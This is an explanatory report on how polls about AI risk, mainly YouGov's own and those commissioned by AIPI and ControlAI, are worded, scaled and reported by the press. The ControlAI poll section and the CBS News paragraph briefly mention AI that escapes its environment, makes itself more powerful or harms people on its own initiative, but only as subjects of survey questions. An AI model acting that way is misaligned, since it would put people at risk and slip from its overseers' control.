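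YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026, after a week of new warnings about AI. In a daily question on 10 September, *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human…* (2026), YouGov also asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This is an improvement in one respect, because respondents judge the risk itself rather than say how they feel about it. But "realistic" is as vague as "concerned", and a respondent who puts the risk at one in a hundred could honestly choose either answer.

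Everyday worries about AI have persisted. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that people were mostly concerned about privacy and trust, and that half of Britons used AI every week.

### Why the question format matters so much

In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens to choose from a list of possible causes of human extinction. Of these, 16% chose AI and 55% chose nuclear war, nearly the same as in Britain two years earlier. Only weeks before, 43% of Americans had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and opinion is very unlikely to have fallen that far in so short a time.

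The cause-list question makes the causes compete. Americans who named any cause chose 2.3 on average, out of a maximum of three, so for many of them adding AI would have meant dropping something else. On a concern scale people can worry about everything at once. A comparison with the April 2023 poll shows which fears survive the competition:

| Cause | Concerned, April 2023 | Chosen from list, August 2025 |
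|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 66% | 55% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

The polls were taken more than two years apart, but the differences are too large for time alone to explain. Nuclear war is a leading fear for most people who worry about it, while AI is not among the top three worries for most people who are concerned about it.

Competition between the options can also distort comparisons between groups. In August 2025, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. The 6-point gap is within the margin of error and doesn't necessarily mean that Republicans feared AI more. Democrats had fewer choices left for AI because 56% of them had used one on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and they were also much more likely to choose a pandemic.

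An open question produces a lower figure still. Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name, without a list, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9% would mention AI. That is about half the share who chose it from YouGov's list in Britain in 2023. A list reminds people of causes they would not have thought of themselves. The open question also affected the top of the ranking. Climate change (58%) came ahead of nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction (42%), the reverse of the order in YouGov's poll. The 100-year limit may have contributed to that, since YouGov's question sets no time limit.

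## Polls for advocacy groups and news organisations, and how the press reported them

### The AI Policy Institute's first poll

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank, launched in August 2023 with a poll. According to its press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI commissioned the survey and YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online on 18–21 July. The margin of error was 3.3 points. AIPI gave the results first to Axios, which published them on 9 August as *Exclusive poll* (2023). AIPI also posted the topline results and the breakdowns by group.

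According to the release, 76% of voters believed that AI might one day threaten humanity's existence, and Republicans (78%) and Democrats (75%) hardly differed. Most voters (82%) didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

AIPI wrote openly that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it meant to use polling to push lawmakers to act.

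The release contains at least two slips. One is that AIPI put the share of respondents who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83% in the opening lines and 86% further down. The 86% figure matches the breakdown recorded by AI Impacts (28% extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely).

The other, more important mistake is in AIPI's report that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. AI Impacts lists two separate questions on this. In one, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 12% wanted to develop it more quickly. In the other, which came after some brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. AIPI seems to have combined the 72% from the first question with the 8% from the second, and Axios repeated the two figures together.

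AIPI published the policy questions in a second release, *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*. In it, 65% of voters supported requiring developers to show that advanced models are safe before releasing them, and 64% supported a package of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits. According to AI Impacts, respondents read brief arguments before answering these two questions.

YouGov also did the fieldwork for AIPI's next poll, of 1,118 voters on 2–6 September, which AIPI published as *Poll shows voters oppose open sourcing AI models* (2023). But YouGov may not have run every AIPI poll. The June method note in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes 1,007 likely voters reached "over web panels" and names no polling company.

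### Why AIPI found 76% and YouGov found 46%

In YouGov's own polls, concern about AI ending the human race was 46% in April 2023 and 43% in November. AIPI's figure, from between those dates, is at least 30 points higher. This is probably because AIPI asked whether a threat was possible while YouGov asked whether people were concerned about it, and many people accept that something could happen without worrying about it.

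But AIPI's question was also about concern, and the word "believe" came from the press release. AI Impacts records that, when asked about a "threat to the existence of the human race", 24% of respondents were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. The first three figures add up to 76%.

The two sets of answers look much more alike when they are lined up by their position on the scale:

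| Position | YouGov, April 2023 | AIPI, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First | very concerned, 19% | extremely concerned, 24% |
| Second | somewhat concerned, 27% | very concerned, 19% |
| Third | not very concerned, 23% | somewhat concerned, 33% |
| Fourth | not concerned at all, 17% | not at all concerned, 18% |
| Remainder | not sure, 13% | 6% |

The top two answers drew 46% in one poll and 43% in the other, and the bottom answer drew almost the same share in both. The main difference was the label on the third answer. Someone mildly sceptical could tell YouGov "not very concerned", but AIPI's scale had nothing between "somewhat" and "not at all". If everyone who told YouGov "not very concerned" had chosen "somewhat", YouGov's total would have been 69%. The other 7 points of the gap between the polls match the fall in the remainder, from 13% to 6%.

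This arithmetic is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the scale caused the whole gap. AIPI also asked about a "threat" to the human race's existence, which is milder than YouGov's "end of the human race". In the British poll of December 2023, 75% were concerned about a possible threat to humanity even though only two of the answers counted as concern, so wording alone could account for much of the gap. A split-sample test that gave each scale to half the respondents could separate the two causes.

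Polling only registered voters explains little of the difference between AIPI's figure and YouGov's. If two thirds of adults are registered and 76% of those are concerned, concerned voters alone make up 51% of all adults, which is more than the total share YouGov found to be concerned. Voters also tend to be older than other adults, and in April 2023 older people were much less concerned than the young, so surveying voters should, if anything, have lowered AIPI's figure.

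The effect of earlier questions is harder to rule out. AIPI's survey also asked about hacking, weapons, accidents and whether people felt afraid of AI, and respondents who had just thought about those things may have been readier to say they were concerned. The best evidence for such an effect comes from the Center for AI Safety's statement, for which YouGov and AIPI both used the same wording. In YouGov's own poll in June 2023, 55% agreed with the statement and 18% disagreed. In AIPI's poll a month later, 70% agreed and 11% disagreed. The margin of error on the difference in agreement is about 4 points. The statement's wording can't explain the 15-point gap, but the earlier questions, the choice of voters or the answer options might. However, YouGov had found the same level of concern twice in April 2023 after asking quite different questions.

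Most of these differences come from the client. AIPI wanted voters' views because politicians answer to voters, and it chose the subjects and wrote the release. YouGov shares responsibility for the scale because its researchers review a client's questions before fielding them. YouGov provided the panel and did the interviewing in both cases, so these are unlikely to have produced a gap this large.

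### ControlAI's British polls

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, commissioned a YouGov poll of 18–19 October 2023. It published the results a week later, shortly before the government's AI safety summit, in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). Among respondents, 78% supported a global watchdog for AI, 60% supported an international treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI, and 57% wanted to slow the growth of AI's capabilities, with 24% against. The release linked to the full results but did not give the sample size.

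Some of the questions were technical. When YouGov asked whether companies should have to register large training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model), 74% agreed, 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. ControlAI took this as a sign of real support, because people could have chosen "don't know" and mostly didn't. More likely, many respondents had never heard of a training run and agreed because registering something with the authorities sounds sensible, which would make their answers the pseudo-opinions that Elsey and Moss warned about.

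YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI's second poll on 16–17 January 2025. ControlAI's summary, *2025 Poll Results* (2025), includes YouGov's standard note on the dates, sample and weighting, but mostly paraphrases the questions. ControlAI released the results with a statement from 16 British lawmakers who wanted binding rules on the most powerful AI. Perrigo's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025) reported the results in TIME a few days before an AI summit in Paris.

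Support fell as the proposals became more restrictive:

| Proposal, January 2025 | Support |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove systems safe before release | 87% |
| Ban AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Ban AI that can make itself more powerful | 63% |
| Ban smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

The 87% is the least informative of these figures, because few people would say that a company should be free to sell something it can't show to be safe, whatever the product. The 60% backed a measure that would require them to give something up, and the same share had supported a treaty to the same effect fifteen months earlier. The two questions differed, so the results don't show a trend, but they suggest that the first wasn't a fluke.

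ControlAI also reported that respondents preferred a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to the current unregulated approach. If the question used those terms, it presented one option as preventing dangers and implied that the other wouldn't.

### The case for and against commissioned polls

Commissioned polls cover policies that YouGov's own polls rarely ask about. YouGov has asked Americans whether they want more regulation, but lawmakers drafting a bill need to know what people think of licences, audits or limits on computing power. AIPI and ControlAI commissioned polls on these measures and made full results available for at least some of the polls.

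Clients do not always get higher figures than YouGov does. AIPI published a poll that found 49% in favour of "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% against. YouGov's own question about a six-month pause found 56% in favour in June 2023 and 58% in August. AIPI's wording, as AI Impacts recorded it, had no time limit and mentioned the law, so it described a stricter measure.

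In AIPI's poll, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, almost the same as the 55% that Monmouth University found by telephone in January 2023. But only 14% opposed it in AIPI's poll, compared with 41% in Monmouth's, probably because 30% of AIPI's respondents said they were unsure, while almost everyone in the Monmouth poll took a side. A campaigner could use AIPI's figures to claim four supporters for every opponent, although Monmouth's suggest that the margin is much smaller when people have to choose.

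GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the evidence by an AI governance research centre outside the campaigns, also found broad support for regulation and careful management of AI. Trust in governments to do this well was often only low to middling. ControlAI's 2025 summary reports 74% support for making a government institute the regulator, but does not cover whether people think the government would regulate AI well. In YouGov's own 2023 polling, 68% of Britons had little or no confidence that it would.

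The main weakness of commissioned polls is that the client decides which parts of a subject to ask about. Even if each question is fair and each percentage accurate, the published results can make the public look more united than it is. Arguments placed before a question and lopsided scales add to the problem, but a careful reader can spot those in the topline more easily than questions the client never asked.

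### Polls with Yahoo, CBS News and The Economist

Polls for news organisations fall between YouGov's own polls and those for advocacy groups. A news organisation has no policy to promote, but it needs a story, and striking questions make better headlines.

In a poll for Yahoo in October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would someday "destroy humanity". YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults on 23–27 October, with a margin of error of 3.1 points (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). The question came after 31 on politics and the economy, including the government shutdown and the new White House ballroom, and then at least 19 on AI. Some of the AI questions were unflattering to the technology, asking whether respondents saw too much AI-made content online (59% did), whether AI had ever fooled them (56%) and whether they could fall in love with a chatbot. Others were more favourable, such as one in which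 85% of chatbot users called the tools helpful. It is hard to say whether the earlier questions raised or lowered the 53% figure.

The Yahoo question measures what people expect, so the closest YouGov result is from April 2023, when 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. The 9-point difference could come from two and a half years of news about AI. The wording could also explain it, since "destroy" might cover the collapse of civilisation as well as the death of everyone.

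CBS News reported that Americans in the September 2026 poll wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative. The distinction between slowing and stopping is useful because respondents who want AI companies to be more careful may support a pause if a poll offers nothing milder.

An earlier CBS News poll shows how much a missing answer option can matter. In May 2026, CBS News reported that 65% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, 18% expected an increase and 17% expected no effect. YouGov's own poll in June 2023 had found 54%, 12% and 14%. Those 2023 figures leave out the fifth of respondents who gave no definite answer, while the CBS News figures add up to 100%. Opinion hardly changed in three years if only definite answers are counted, which makes the 2023 shares 68%, 15% and 18%.

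The topline of the CBS News poll gives exact wording, breakdowns and a formula for the margin of error, but it starts at question 29, with a note that the organisation was holding some questions for later. Yahoo's topline starts at question 1 and runs in order, so only its readers can see which questions came just before those on AI.

The Economist's poll of 18–21 September 2026 asked how serious the risks of AI were. YouGov reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. The question didn't single out extinction, so respondents who gave that answer could have been worried about jobs, fraud or electricity bills instead.

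### How the client's name gets lost

In August 2023 WIOD, a Miami radio station owned by iHeart, posted *Poll*, a short item on its website about "a new poll from YouGov". It reported that 62% of registered voters were concerned about the growth of AI, about one in five were excited and 16% were neutral. It also said that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. These figures all match AIPI's July survey, so this was AIPI's poll, but the station didn't mention the client.

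The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* covered the same results. It named AIPI as the client and YouGov as the pollster, and gave the dates, sample and margin of error, but it described AIPI as a think tank for measuring public opinion and providing expertise. Axios came closer to warning its readers by adding that AIPI "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment".

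A summary can also omit a client that the original report named. Perrigo wrote in TIME that YouGov surveyed Britons on behalf of ControlAI, a non-profit focused on AI risks. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, a digest of the TIME article for a technology forum, called this "a YouGov poll" without mentioning ControlAI. Sometimes the pollster is omitted instead. IAPP's *Poll* (2023), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, summarised another outlet's report and credited the July survey to AIPI without mentioning YouGov.

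Two news reports also broadened the description of who was polled. AIPI surveyed registered voters, but DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) described them as "US adults" and Tech Newsday's *Americans worried about AI risks* described them as "Americans".

Leaving out the client's name misleads readers most when they compare polls. A reader who believed that both figures were YouGov's own could wrongly conclude that the share of Americans who feared for the human race fell from about three quarters in July 2023 to 43% in November. This mistake is less likely with polls for news organisations because they usually carry both names. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) credits "a new Economist/YouGov poll" in its first sentence. Polls for advocacy groups have no such joint name, and YouGov is the name that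 journalists recognise.

### What journalists did with the questions

YouGov made it fairly easy to report its first results well, because the opening paragraph of its article on the second April 2023 poll gave the concern figure and added that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. Druke and his colleagues at FiveThirtyEight focused on the question wording.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) went further and called survey results on extinction "striking but misleading". It argued that people can't really believe the risk from AI is as high as 15%, the median in one survey, because they rate several other dangers as greater. This assumes people's answers about different dangers are consistent, and the April 2023 poll showed that they often aren't. But the paper was right that a figure for AI means little without figures for other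 threats.

Later coverage varied in how fully it described the polls. Nanji, writing about YouGov's poll of December 2024, kept the word "concerned" and gave the dates and the sample. Draeger (2026), in the February article *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, credited The Economist and YouGov for several percentages on jobs and the economy, but paraphrased the questions, left out the dates and sample size, and didn't mention extinction. The headline of Hale (2026), *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, was about the companies' reputation and didn't mention extinction either.

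The most common distortion is to report one attitude as another. AIPI itself reported concern as belief in its release, and The Hill and WIOD repeated this. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* came closest to the actual question, describing voters as "worried" about an existential threat. It also gave the matching figures of 82% for slowing AI down and 8% for speeding it up. The article includes other figures missing from the release, such as the 13% who trusted technology executives, so its writer had probably consulted the topline results.

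Press reports can also present a likelihood as a certainty. Asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, a majority of Yahoo's respondents chose "likely". Android Central's headline, *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, left out the probability. Someone who thinks a disaster is somewhat likely may still expect to avoid it.
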